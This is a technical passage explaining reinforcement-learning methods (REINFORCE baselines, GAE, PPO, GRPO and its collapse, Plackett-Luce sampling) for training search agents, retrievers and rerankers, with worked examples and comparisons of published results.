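REINFORCE's gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose the reasoner can start the Burma question with one of two queries. The good query always leads to the right answer and the bad one never does, and the policy picks the good one 40% of the time. If a single parameter controls this choice through a sigmoid, $\nabla\log\pi$ is $0.6$ for the good query and $-0.4$ for the bad one. The table shows the update from one rollout, where a positive number makes the good query more likely.

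| Number multiplied by $\nabla\log\pi$ | Update after good query | Update after bad query | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.086 |
| Reward of 11 or 10 | 6.60 | −4.00 | 0.24 | 27 |
| Either reward, minus its average | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.010 |

All three rows have the same mean, so with enough rollouts they produce the same update. But subtracting the average reward cuts the variance about ninefold for the first row and almost 3,000-fold for the second. The second row matters for preference reward models because their scores have an arbitrary offset.

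The number subtracted is the *baseline*. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the standard proof that it leaves the mean alone. For any baseline $b(s)$ that depends on the state but not on the action,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[b(s)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=b(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

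The probabilities of all possible actions always sum to 1, so they can't all increase together. Adding the same constant to every action's reward therefore leaves the expected update unchanged.

### Value networks and the advantage

Actor-critic methods use a value network's forecast as the baseline. The network's loss is the squared error between its forecast and a target,

$$\mathcal L_V=\big(V_\phi(s_t)-V_t^{\text{target}}\big)^2,$$

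where the simplest target is the return the rollout went on to earn. In the successful Burma rollout from the first section, the forecast after the first search was 0.55 and the final reward was 1, so the loss at that point is $0.45^2\approx0.20$. No single rollout can show that 0.55 was right, but over many rollouts the forecast with the lowest squared error is the average return.

The exact advantage of an action is $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Nobody knows this number during training, so the algorithm has to estimate it. One estimate uses only the next forecast:

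$$\delta_t=R_{t+1}+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

This is the *temporal-difference error*, the change in the forecast over one action plus any reward received. The forecasts in the Burma rollout were 0.40, 0.55 and 0.90, followed by a reward of 1. With $\gamma=1$, the errors are 0.15 for the first search, 0.35 for the second and 0.10 for the answer.

Another estimate is the whole remaining return minus the forecast, which gives 0.60, 0.45 and 0.10. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, showed how to blend the two with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

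$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

| Action | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Second search | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With $\lambda=0$ the estimate has less variance and more bias. The first search still gets 0.15 even if the reasoner later makes a mistake, because nothing after the next forecast affects the estimate. But the estimate depends on accurate forecasts. If the value network wrongly forecast 0.30 after the first search, that search would get $-0.10$ and training would discourage it.

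Setting $\lambda=1$ removes bias from the value network but increases variance. The first search gets 0.60 regardless of the network's later predictions, but it would get $-0.40$ if the reasoner later misread a passage. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ reduce this variance but let in some of the network's bias. Lowering $\gamma$ below 1 also reduces variance, but adds bias even when the value network is perfect.

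### PPO

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so engineers want to use each batch for several updates. But after the first update, the policy is no longer the one that produced the rollouts. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that applying the plain policy gradient repeatedly to the same batch often damages the policy.

Their algorithm, PPO, tracks how far each action's probability has moved since the rollouts,

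$$w_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

and maximises

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(w_t\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit, and $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2. The second search in the Burma rollout has an advantage of 0.45, so the objective rises as the query becomes more likely, until the query is 1.2 times as likely as it was. Beyond that the objective is flat, so making the query even more likely gains nothing. For an action with a negative advantage, the objective is flat once the ratio falls below 0.8.

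Taking the minimum makes the clipping one-sided. If updates on other rollouts had halved the probability of that good query, $w_t$ would be 0.5 and the unclipped term would be smaller, so the gradient would still push the probability back up.

One round of PPO on a search agent therefore goes as follows:

1. The current policy produces a batch of rollouts, and the evaluator scores them.
2. The value network gives a forecast for each state, and the algorithm computes the advantages.
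3. Several small updates raise the clipped objective and lower the value network's loss.
4. The updated policy becomes the "old" policy, and the next round starts.

Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping with $\varepsilon=0.2$ gave an average score of 0.82, while putting no limit on the updates gave $-0.39$, which is worse than random.

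### The KL penalty

Clipping limits each round but not the total drift over hundreds of rounds. For that, RLHF and many search agents use a KL penalty. The objective in Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, one of the first search agents trained this way, is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

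Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the rollout and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the fixed reference model. If a rollout is ten times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference model, the penalty is $\beta\ln10\approx2.3\beta$. Jin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, which makes the penalty 0.0023, a weak constraint compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty in PPO, but it measured distance from the previous round's policy, so it limited the change in each round but not the total drift. It scored 0.74 at best on the robotics tasks, a little below clipping. The two penalties share a name and a formula, and papers on search agents use both. The section on ways to limit over-optimisation covers how well the reference-model penalty protects against a faulty evaluator.

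### GRPO

PPO for language models typically keeps four models in memory: the policy, the value network, the reference model and the reward model. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the value network and uses the average reward of a group of rollouts on the same question as the baseline. With rewards $R_1,\dots,R_n$, every token the policy wrote in rollout $i$ gets the same advantage,

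$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1n\sum_jR_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_j(R_j-\mu)^2.$$

*Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) uses this version, with the population standard deviation, and adds a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages then go into PPO's clipped objective, usually with a KL penalty added to the loss.

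Suppose the reasoner attempts the Burma question eight times, and one attempt earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125\times0.875}\approx0.331$. The successful attempt gets an advantage of $0.875/0.331\approx2.65$, and each failed attempt gets $-0.38$.

| Rewarded rollouts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
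|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none / 0 | 0 / none |

A rare success therefore counts for much more than a common one. (Code that divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ gives 2.47 and 0.54 where the table has 2.65 and 0.58.)

In the last row, all the rewards are equal, so each one equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the question contributes no reward gradient. This is common on very easy and very hard questions. If the policy succeeds half the time, eight independent attempts all have the same outcome in under 1% of groups, but at a success rate of 5% or 95%, this happens in about 66% of groups. Mishra and colleagues point out that GRPO in effect concentrates training on questions the policy sometimes gets right.

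When the reward gives partial credit, dividing by the standard deviation can give a wrong answer the same advantage as a correct one. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, but one answers "Konbaung dynasty" and gets an F1 score of 0.5 for the word "dynasty", while the others get 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both half what they were with a single reward of 1, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer.

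### Masking the retrieved text

In the Burma rollout, the retrieved passages appear as ordinary tokens between the first query and the next piece of reasoning. If the loss included them, the update would make the reasoner more likely to produce passages about Saw Lu if the rollout succeeded and less likely if it failed.

Retrieved passages come from the environment, so the derivation of the policy gradient excludes their tokens. In practice, the training code gives each token a mask of 1 if the policy wrote it and 0 if the search engine inserted it, and only tokens with a 1 count towards the loss and the KL penalty. The passages stay in the context and still affect what the policy writes next.

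Jin and colleagues measured the effect by training models with PPO on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with exact match as the reward. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without it. The 3B model averaged 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without it, although it did slightly better without the mask on two of the hardest multi-step sets, MuSiQue and Bamboogle.

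### Does a long search need a value network?

GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same advantage, which seems like a serious drawback when a rollout has several searches. In a Burma rollout, for example, both searches go well, but the reasoner misreads the passages and answers "Konbaung dynasty". The evaluator checks for an exact match and gives a reward of 0. To keep the numbers comparable, the last column omits the division by the standard deviation and assumes a group average of 0.40.

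| Action | Value network, $\lambda=0$ | Value network, $\lambda=1$ | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 0.15 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Second search | 0.35 | −0.55 | −0.40 |
| Wrong answer | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.40 |

Only the first column shows the blame assigned correctly. Mishra and colleagues argue that the group average estimates only the starting state's value, and that it becomes increasingly wrong as the rollout moves to states with other values. They call this error a bias that grows with each stage, and conclude that GRPO is inherently a method for single-turn tasks.

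"Bias" is too strong a word if it means that training moves in the wrong direction on average. After the first Burma search, the right baseline is 0.55 but GRPO subtracts 0.40, so the second query gets 0.15 too much. Every other query the reasoner might have written at that point would get the same extra 0.15, and the proof given earlier shows that a constant added to all of them cancels. Rewards already received cancel for the same reason. GRPO's updates are noisier, though, and the noise probably gets worse with more turns. Mishra and colleagues' experiments don't test the multi-turn claim, because they trained a 4B model on GSM8K, where each rollout is a single answer to a maths problem.

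De Oliveira and colleagues tested long tasks, but in classical control problems with no language model. PPO with a value network clearly beat GRPO and several other methods without a value network on four of five tasks, including a simulated humanoid. The exception was CartPole, a short pole-balancing task. These tasks have no prompt to repeat, so the researchers formed groups from episodes running in parallel. Such groups give a worse baseline than eight attempts at one question, so the result may overstate GRPO's weakness in language tasks.

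#### GRPO's collapse in search training

Jin and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on actual search, with up to four actions per question. GRPO learned faster because PPO's value network took time to produce useful forecasts. But after many steps, GRPO's reward collapsed, while PPO's stayed stable. Neither algorithm had clearly better final scores. GRPO was about one point ahead on three of four models, and PPO was eight points ahead on the fourth.

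In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated why GRPO training collapses. They trained the same four models with GRPO, and every model's reward dropped to zero within 300 steps. In one run, the first warning was a decline in the probability the model gave to *correct* rollouts. This probability stayed flat at first, then fell slowly between steps 60 and 120 even though the reward was still rising. After about step 120 the probability fell sharply, the gradients became enormous, and training broke down.

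Failed rollouts often begin just like successful ones, so lowering the probability of a failed rollout also lowers the probability of the good actions it shares with a successful one. This effect is called *likelihood displacement*. By training step 140, the first query in about 60% of failed rollouts retrieved the same documents as the first query of a correct one. The effect is strongest when the model already assigns the failed text a low probability, because the gradient is then larger, so each fall in probability makes the next one worse. Retrieved passages strengthen the effect because the model assigns lower probabilities to whatever it writes after reading text unlike its own.

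Deng and colleagues took the model at several points in training, applied a single GRPO update for one question at a time, and measured how the likelihood of the correct rollouts changed. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made them *less* likely for more than half of the questions.

Their remedy is a penalty that applies when an update lowers the total probability of an action in a rollout with a zero or positive advantage. It counts only the tokens that became less likely. A weight of 0.2 prevented collapse in all four models, but a weight of 0.01 only delayed it by about 20 steps. The table shows average exact match over the seven benchmarks. "Base" models have had only general pretraining, and "instruct" models have also been trained to follow instructions.

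| Qwen2.5 model | PPO (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3 | 31.2 | 44.0 |
| 3B instruct | 32.5 | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| 7B base | 43.1 | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| 7B instruct | 38.5 | 39.6 | 48.3 |

The 3B base model tended to search only once, so it needed a variant with a weaker penalty on the answer's tokens. Without that change, it scored 36.0%. The PPO and GRPO columns are Jin and colleagues' published scores. Deng and colleagues did not reproduce them, and their own runs allowed three turns instead of four. Even so, the gaps are large, and the repaired GRPO has no value network, so the collapse is weak evidence that search agents need one.

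*Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the collapse in a different set-up, with F1 as the reward and a reranker after the retriever. GRPO collapsed at step 58 of 205 with Qwen2.5-7B and at step 40 of 205 with a 3B Llama model. The paper counted a search as probably correct if every document it returned had also appeared in a successful rollout for the same question. By that measure, 43.97% of the searches that GRPO penalised on the 7B model were probably correct. People checked 100 of these searches and judged 89 to be helpful.

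Wu and colleagues blame the collapse on negative advantages that outweighed the positive ones for almost all of training. GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the rollouts in a group, so the imbalance presumably arises when the code counts tokens, for instance because failed rollouts are longer. Their method reduces the penalty on a search according to the share of its documents that successful rollouts also found, and scales up the positive advantages of final answers until they match the negative ones. It averaged an F1 of 56.7 on the 7B model, against 54.7 for Deng and colleagues' penalty and 49.2 for plain GRPO. Deng and colleagues' penalty also stopped the collapse on the Llama model, but it did not produce a usable Qwen2.5-3B model, the size at which they had reported large gains.

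Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a third account in *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*. They observed that PPO's ratio $w_t$ drifted towards zero late in GRPO training. The gradient for an action is proportional to $w_t$, so a good action whose probability has fallen far enough can no longer recover, and clipping does not restore it. They added a KL penalty towards the previous round's policy, applied only to tokens that had a positive advantage and had become less likely. Their 3B instruct model averaged 44.2%, almost exactly what Deng and colleagues got with the same model.

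All three explanations describe good actions losing probability, and all three remedies protect those actions. A small experiment by Jin and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained the 7B base model with groups of five, three and one rollouts, and the averages were 35.0%, 36.3% and 41.0% respectively. With one rollout there is no group to compare with, and they describe the method as plain REINFORCE. If that means no baseline, a failed rollout has a reward of 0 and produces no update, so the good searches in it don't lose probability. In this case, avoiding negative updates seems to have helped more than reducing variance with a baseline.

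#### PPO with one step per turn

Jin and colleagues found that PPO stayed stable in their runs, but probably not because it credited good searches correctly. They set $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 1, which makes a failed rollout count against all its searches, including good ones, as in the middle column of the Konbaung table.

Most implementations have to keep $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ close to 1 because they treat each token as one action, and a rollout can have thousands of tokens. With $\gamma\lambda=0.95$, a temporal-difference error 1,000 tokens later is multiplied by $0.95^{1000}\approx5\times10^{-23}$, so the first query would get almost no credit for the final answer. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead treats everything the model writes in one turn as one action, and the value network makes one forecast per turn. With the same $\gamma\lambda$, the factor four turns later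 is still 0.81, so lower settings become usable, and the paper found that $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.9$ worked well. Clipping also applies to a whole turn at once.

They compared this version with token-level PPO and GRPO on WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model searches for a product and buys it, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Neither task involves answering questions from documents, although WebShop does involve writing queries. The scores are average rewards, on a different scale for each task.

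| Task | Model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

When GRPO training didn't crash, it did about as well as token-level PPO, so the main benefit of the value network was preventing crashes. Working by turn rather than by token helped little on WebShop but a lot on Sokoban, where a bad push can't be undone. To stop GRPO from crashing on WebShop, Li and colleagues tried dropping the division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty, and using more questions with fewer rollouts each. None of these changes worked, but Li and colleagues did not try a penalty like Deng and colleagues'.

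#### The cost of a value network

A value network for a language model is usually another language model of similar size, which needs its own memory and training. It is also hard to tune. Li and colleagues found that it needed a learning rate five to ten times the policy's, and that even slight changes to either rate could make training unstable or ruin it. A value network can also fail outright, as one did in the reranker study described in the next section.

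A drawback of GRPO is that it needs several rollouts per question. In Li and colleagues' starting configuration, a batch of 32 rollouts covered two questions with GRPO and 32 with PPO. PPO did best with one rollout per question, which they attribute to the value network learning more from varied problems.

For question-answering search with a handful of turns, the evidence favours GRPO with some protection for good actions, because it beat the published PPO scores without needing a value network. The evidence for a value network is stronger on longer tasks where early mistakes are harmful, but it comes from Sokoban and simulated robots. None of these papers compares a stabilised GRPO with turn-level PPO on the same search questions.

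## Training retrievers and rerankers from reward

Computing the policy gradient requires the probability of each action the policy took. A language model samples its text, so it provides a probability for every token. An ordinary retriever scores every passage and returns the $k$ best without sampling, so the same query always produces the same list.

Eight rollouts that reach the same query may earn different rewards because the reasoner wrote different text each time. But all eight used the same passages, so the differences don't show which passages would have been better. Differentiating through the ranking doesn't help either, because a tiny change in the passage scores usually leaves the order, and so the reward, unchanged.

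Retrievers have room to improve. Zhou and Chen (2025, *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning*) tested several retrievers with the same language model on Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-step questions. The model answered 43% of the questions correctly with the best retriever, but it answered 77% correctly with at least one of the retrievers. Some of that gap is presumably luck, since each extra retriever gives the model another try.

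### Sampling a ranked list

The usual remedy is to draw the list at random during training, with higher-scoring passages more likely to appear. The *Plackett-Luce model* draws the first passage from a softmax over the scores, removes it, draws the second from those that remain, and so on. An ordered list then has the probability

$$\pi_\theta(d_1,\dots,d_k\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\exp\big(f_\theta(s,d_i)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{d\notin\{d_1,\dots,d_{i-1}\}}\exp\big(f_\theta(s,d)/\alpha\big)},$$

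where $f_\theta(s,d)$ is the retriever's score for passage $d$ in state $s$. The temperature $\alpha$ controls how often lower-scoring passages get a chance.

Suppose the reasoner has asked for Naratheinkha's father and the retriever must return two of three passages. A passage about Saw Lu scores 2, a passage that names the father scores 1, and a passage about a temple scores 0. With $\alpha=1$, their probabilities of being drawn first are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probability of drawing the father passage first and the Saw Lu passage second is

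$$0.245\times\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^0}\approx0.216.$$

Ordinary top-$k$ retrieval would always put Saw Lu first.

If a list has a positive advantage, training makes it more likely. Each draw pushes the chosen passage's score up by one minus its probability, and pushes the score of every other remaining passage down by that passage's probability. The table shows the total push on each score for two lists with an advantage of 1.

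| List drawn | Probability | Saw Lu | Father | Temple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father, then Saw Lu | 0.216 | −0.55 | +0.76 | −0.21 |
| Saw Lu, then father | 0.486 | +0.33 | +0.02 | −0.36 |

Adding a tenth of each amount in the first row to the corresponding score raises that list's probability from 0.216 to 0.236. A negative advantage reverses all the signs.

In the second row, the Saw Lu passage gains far more than the passage that helped. The reward is for the whole list, so one sample can't show which passage was useful. Training has to rely on other samples, such as lists that pair the Saw Lu passage with the temple passage. Those lists fail, which lowers the Saw Lu passage's score again.

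*Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (2021) applies REINFORCE to these rankings. It draws the lists by Gumbel sampling, which adds random noise to every score and sorts the results. *Low-variance estimation in the Plackett-Luce model via quasi-Monte Carlo sampling* (2022) notes that such gradient estimates typically have high variance, which can slow training, and that sampling can take a lot of computation.

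The method also applies outside question answering. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) uses Plackett-Luce sampling in machine translation to train the retriever that supplies reference documents, with translation quality as the reward.

### HARR

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for History-Aware Dense Retriever in RAG* introduces HARR, a method that applies Plackett-Luce sampling to search agents. Its retriever reads the search history as well as the current query, because whether a list of passages succeeds can depend on that history. The history contains the original question, the earlier queries and the reasoner's summary of what each search found. The encoder turns the history and current query into one vector, so the query "father of Naratheinkha" can retrieve different passages depending on what earlier searches found.

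Training works as follows:

1. The reasoner, which stays fixed, attempts each question eight times. At every search, the retriever takes its 30 highest-scoring passages and draws an ordered list of three from them.
2. The F1 score of the final answer is the only reward.
3. GRPO compares the eight rewards and gives every list in a rollout the same advantage.
4. PPO's clipped objective, without a KL penalty, updates the encoder that reads the query and history. The passage vectors stay frozen.

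Restricting the draw to 30 passages leaves $30\times29\times28=24{,}360$ possible ordered lists of three and avoids a softmax over the entire collection. A passage ranked 31st can't be drawn, so reward can't directly raise its rank, although it may enter the pool later as training changes the query vector. Freezing the passage vectors avoids re-encoding Wikipedia after each update, but the retriever then can't learn to separate two passages whose vectors are nearly identical.

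The experiments used two reasoners: Qwen3-8B, prompted to alternate between reasoning and searching, and the 7B model from Search-R1, which had already been trained with PPO to search. The table reports exact match averaged over two datasets (HotpotQA and Natural Questions) and two retriever sizes (0.6B and 4B). It also includes an older method from *REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023), which trains the retriever to copy a language model's preferences.

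| Reasoner | Original retriever (%) | REPLUG (%) | HARR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 30.73 | 30.79 | 31.39 |
| Search-R1, 7B | 40.69 | 40.78 | 41.11 |

HARR's gains over the original retriever are 0.66 and 0.42 points. The paper lists relative gains, so its "+2.21%" on one test is a rise from 43.95 to 44.92. The largest gain in any setting was 1.06 points, on HotpotQA with the prompted reasoner and the 4B retriever. With the 0.6B retriever on Natural Questions, the method had almost no effect with either reasoner. These results fit the idea that history matters most for multi-step questions, but the differences are so small that confirming the pattern would require repeated training runs.

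Removing one ingredient at a time shows that history and reinforcement learning depend on each other. These results are for the prompted reasoner.

| History in the state | Reinforcement learning | HotpotQA, 0.6B (%) | HotpotQA, 4B (%) | Average of all four settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 28.74 | 31.28 | 30.73 |
| no | yes | 29.37 | 31.56 | 30.95 |
| yes | no | 27.52 | 31.42 | 30.43 |
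| yes | yes | 29.60 | 32.34 | 31.39 |

Adding history without further training made the small retriever worse, probably because its original training used queries without history. The same mismatch would explain why reward fell at the start of HARR's training before it rose. On HotpotQA, reinforcement learning alone produced most of the small retriever's gain, while the 4B retriever needed both history and reinforcement learning.

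*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for History-Aware Dense Retriever in RAG* also reports larger gradients with history than without it, and interprets them as a sign of a clearer training signal. This is weak evidence, because noise also makes gradients larger. The method has the advantage of being quick to train, with each run taking 100 steps and about three hours at most. The trained retriever also adds no extra model at inference.

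### Sampling the query vector

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space*, put the randomness in the query vector instead of the list. If $h$ is the vector the encoder produces for a query, training draws a nearby vector $e$ with probability density

$$\pi_\theta(e\mid q)\propto\exp(\kappa\,h^\top e),$$

where both vectors have length 1 and $\kappa$ sets how close to $h$ the samples stay. Each sampled vector then runs an ordinary top-$k$ search over the full index, so there is no pool of 30 to restrict the outcome. When a sample earns more than the average of the other samples for the same question, the update turns $h$ towards it.

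They trained a 0.6B query encoder on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, keeping the index and a 7B reader fixed. The reader searched once per question and received ten passages. One of their rewards was nDCG, a ranking score that requires labelled passages and gives more credit when relevant ones appear near the top. The table shows exact match on the two training datasets and five others.

| Training | Two training datasets (%) | Five other datasets (%) | All seven (%) |
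|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.79 | 31.71 | 32.30 |
| Contrastive, on labelled passages | 33.63 | 30.19 | 31.18 |
| Reward: nDCG | 34.66 | 31.38 | 32.32 |
| Reward: answer F1 | 34.71 | 31.38 | 32.33 |
| Reward: average of nDCG and F1 | 34.82 | 32.21 | 32.96 |

With F1 as the only reward, the retriever gained 0.92 points on the datasets it trained on and lost 0.33 on the others, so the overall average barely changed. Only the mixed reward improved scores on both groups. These results come from a single random seed, so the half-point differences may not be reliable.

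The same approach had a much larger effect when the reward graded every candidate passage. Liu and colleagues trained a 0.6B retriever on 4,963 queries with graded relevance labels from a language model, sampling both query and document vectors. Its nDCG on BRIGHT, a retrieval benchmark whose queries require reasoning, rose from 15.10 to 23.38 on a 100-point scale. But contrastive training on the same queries, which uses no reinforcement learning, reached 22.64, so most of the improvement probably came from the labels.

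Graded labels also gave a higher score than yes-or-no labels (22.72 versus 17.45) when nDCG was the only reward. An answer reward is coarser than either because it gives one number for the whole list of passages.

Noise is a particular problem for this method because most of the random change in a long vector has no effect on any candidate's score. Liu and colleagues remove those components before computing the gradient, which cut the gradient's variance by a factor of 291 to 590 and added about 1.5 points on BRIGHT. They don't use this step when searching a full index, because the removed components could affect whether a passage outside the retrieved list enters it.

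### Rerankers and the reference baseline

A reranker processes the query and a passage together, which is too slow for millions of passages but feasible for the hundred or so that a first search returns. Reinforcement learning is easier with a reranker than with a retriever because the candidate pool is small and there are no stored passage vectors to go out of date.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, call their method RRPO. A keyword search fetches 100 passages, and the reranker draws from them one at a time, again using Plackett-Luce. After each draw, a frozen language model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers the question from the passages drawn so far. The reward at that step is

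$$r_t=\mathrm{EM}+\mathrm{F1}+\mathrm{Hit},$$

where Hit is 1 if the response contains the reference answer and −1 otherwise. An exact answer therefore earns 3, and a completely wrong one earns −1. The reranker gets a reward after every passage, without anyone labelling passages.

They first tried training a value network to predict these rewards, but it was ineffective. They attribute this to the reward taking only a few distinct values, while a network's predictions vary smoothly. Episodes are also short, with three draws on HotpotQA and five on AmbigNQ, a version of Natural Questions with clearer wording.

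RRPO uses the original reranker as its baseline instead. For step $t$, the original reranker picks its $t$ best passages, the reader answers from those, and the reward for that answer becomes $V_t$. If the last sampled passage leads to an exact answer while the original reranker's list leads to a wrong one, the difference in reward is $3-(-1)=4$. The reader always gives the same answer to the same input, so the training code can store and reuse its responses. This cut reader calls by nearly half late in training.

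Generalized advantage estimation is meant to use a forecast of all the reward still to come, but $V_t$ isn't one, despite the notation. So at earlier steps, a list that only matches the original reranker can have a nonzero advantage. This probably adds some noise to the updates, but it doesn't bias them on average, because $V_t$ depends only on the question and the step.

The table shows exact match for four rerankers before and after training.

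| Reranker | HotpotQA before (%) | HotpotQA after (%) | AmbigNQ before (%) | AmbigNQ after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3 | 17.03 | 18.43 | 31.17 | 32.52 |
| bge | 28.06 | 28.12 | 31.37 | 32.37 |
| jina | 28.09 | 29.26 | 32.27 | 32.86 |
| gte | 28.24 | 30.03 | 35.51 | 36.56 |

Training with reward improved all eight results, by 0.06 to 1.79 points. The average gain was about 1.1 points on HotpotQA and 1.0 on AmbigNQ. Adding the untrained gte reranker to the keyword search had already raised exact match by 4.0 and 15.2 points respectively, so having a good reranker mattered more than training it with reward. On HotpotQA, the qwen3 reranker did worse than no reranker, and training only slightly narrowed the gap.

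The gains are small but probably real, at least for gte. Over repeated runs, its exact match on HotpotQA averaged 29.89% with a standard deviation of 0.09.

RRPO also keeps the reranker close to its starting point, which might limit the gains. Its KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, and the published formula computes PPO's ratio relative to the original reranker instead of the previous round's policy. If the code does the same, the clipped objective stops rewarding increases in a passage's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its value before training. But the pseudocode also stores the previous policy's probabilities, so it is unclear which version the experiments used.

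A reranker trained with one reader also helped others. Training with the 7B reader improved exact match on HotpotQA from 22.59% to 23.66% for a 3B reader and from 31.83% to 33.26% for a 14B one. Wu and colleagues also report gains for GPT-4o and other commercial models, and with two other prompt formats. Transfer to harder questions was weaker. On MuSiQue, F1 with one passage rose only from 16.33 to 16.35, since the reranker can't select evidence that the keyword search missed.

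### Comparing baselines

Wu and colleagues' results for the value network are better than their description of it suggests. On AmbigNQ with one passage, the untrained gte reranker had an F1 of 48.55, PPO with a value network reached 48.97, and RRPO reached 49.67. With three passages, PPO's results were inconsistent and roughly level with the untrained reranker's. The value network was less useful than the reference baseline, but training with it didn't seriously harm the reranker.

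*Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a broader set of baselines on a different task, translating questions about US geography into formal programs. The retriever chooses four worked examples to show the language model, and the reward is the structural overlap between the generated program and the correct one.

In the Plackett-Luce model, a passage's score doesn't depend on what is already in the list, so two passages with the same fact can both score highly. Long and colleagues' retriever addresses this by adding the vectors of the examples already chosen to the query vector before scoring the next one, so it can learn to choose examples that complement each other.

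The retriever first learned from examples chosen to cover the parts of the correct program, and was then trained further with reinforcement learning. The table gives average exact-match accuracy over eight data splits.

| Training after the supervised stage | Baseline | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.4 |
| REINFORCE | none | 34.6 |
| ReMax | reward of the current policy's top choices | 40.8 |
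| Leave-one-out | average reward of the other samples | 48.2 |
| GRPO | group average, divided by the standard deviation | 51.0 |

Only GRPO improved on the supervised retriever in all eight splits. REINFORCE without a baseline made it worse in every split, and in one, accuracy fell from 58.73% to 10.84%.

Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its group average and the leave-one-out baseline give the same advantages up to a constant factor. The 2.8-point gap must therefore come from that division or from the KL penalty, which Long and colleagues put in the loss for GRPO and in the reward for the other methods. A better-tuned learning rate might have closed some of the gap.

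Like RRPO, ReMax compares a sampled list with a greedy one, but here it made the retriever worse in all eight splits. Sampled lists probably do worse than the greedy list most of the time, which would make most advantages negative. Negative advantages can destabilise search agents, as the previous section described. RRPO subtracts a running average from its advantages, which may prevent this.

Starting with supervised training also mattered. GRPO without it reached 72.86% accuracy on the standard split, while supervised training alone reached 77.85%.

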